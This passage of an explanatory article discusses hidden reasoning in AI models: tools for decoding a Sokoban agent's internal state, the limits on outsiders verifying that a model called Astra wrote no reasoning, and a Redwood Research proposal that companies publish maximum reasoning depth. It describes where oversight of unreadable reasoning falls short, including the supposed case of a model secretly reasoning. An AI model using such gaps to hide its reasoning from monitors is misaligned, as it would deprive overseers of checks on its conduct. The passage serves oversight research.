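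Research on game-playing agents seems to have had little influence on either tool. The most similar work from that research is the autoencoder that Koul and colleagues used in 2018 to compress the memory of Atari agents. The natural language autoencoder has the same structure, but uses sentences instead of units that take three values. Autoencoders are decades older than both, so the similarity is not evidence of influence. The wider discussion of hidden reasoning in frontier models has also developed without drawing on research on these agents. Redwood Research's document on depth lists more than thirty works, and none is a study of a game-playing agent.

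The agent could still help test the tool. A network trained only on Sokoban has no vocabulary, so a researcher would have to supply a small one, with phrases such as "the box in row 3, column 4 goes right". The first network would describe the agent's hidden state in these terms, and the second would rebuild the state from the description. Because Taufeeque and colleagues have already worked out what most of the channels hold, the researcher could measure how often a description that lets the second network rebuild the state well is also true. Researchers have no independent account of any frontier model's hidden states that is detailed enough for the same check.

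### What outsiders cannot check

Someone who rents access to Astra can choose the questions, forbid written reasoning and record the answers. But the evidence that the model wrote no reasoning comes partly from OpenAI, whose software reports how many reasoning tokens each answer used. Subramani and the arithmetic test both used that count. Subramani argues that a model secretly writing out its reasoning would not have failed his harder questions, which makes the count more believable.

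Without the weights, outsiders cannot vary the number of loops, as Lu and colleagues did with Huginn, or patch activations from one run into another. They also cannot find out how many loops Astra was trained with, which determines whether Greenblatt's dial exists. For the same reason, when Astra fails a question, they cannot tell whether it lacked a fact, ran out of depth, or found the answer and then lost it.

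OpenAI could answer some of these questions without revealing enough for others to copy the model. Redwood Research proposes that companies publish the greatest depth their systems reach in practice, and suggests that the greatest depth at which they would still perform well is also worth knowing. The second figure directly addresses the dial. A company can calculate a design's depth before training, so it could also announce a large increase in advance. The published depth would have to cover everything the system does between one piece of readable text and the next, including anything it carries over in its cache, to prevent the confusion over tokens and whole answers.

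Such a figure would set an upper limit on the length of a hidden chain of reasoning. It would not show whether Astra had followed one on a particular question, or what the steps were. To find that out, someone would have to read and edit Astra's activations, which would require OpenAI's permission.
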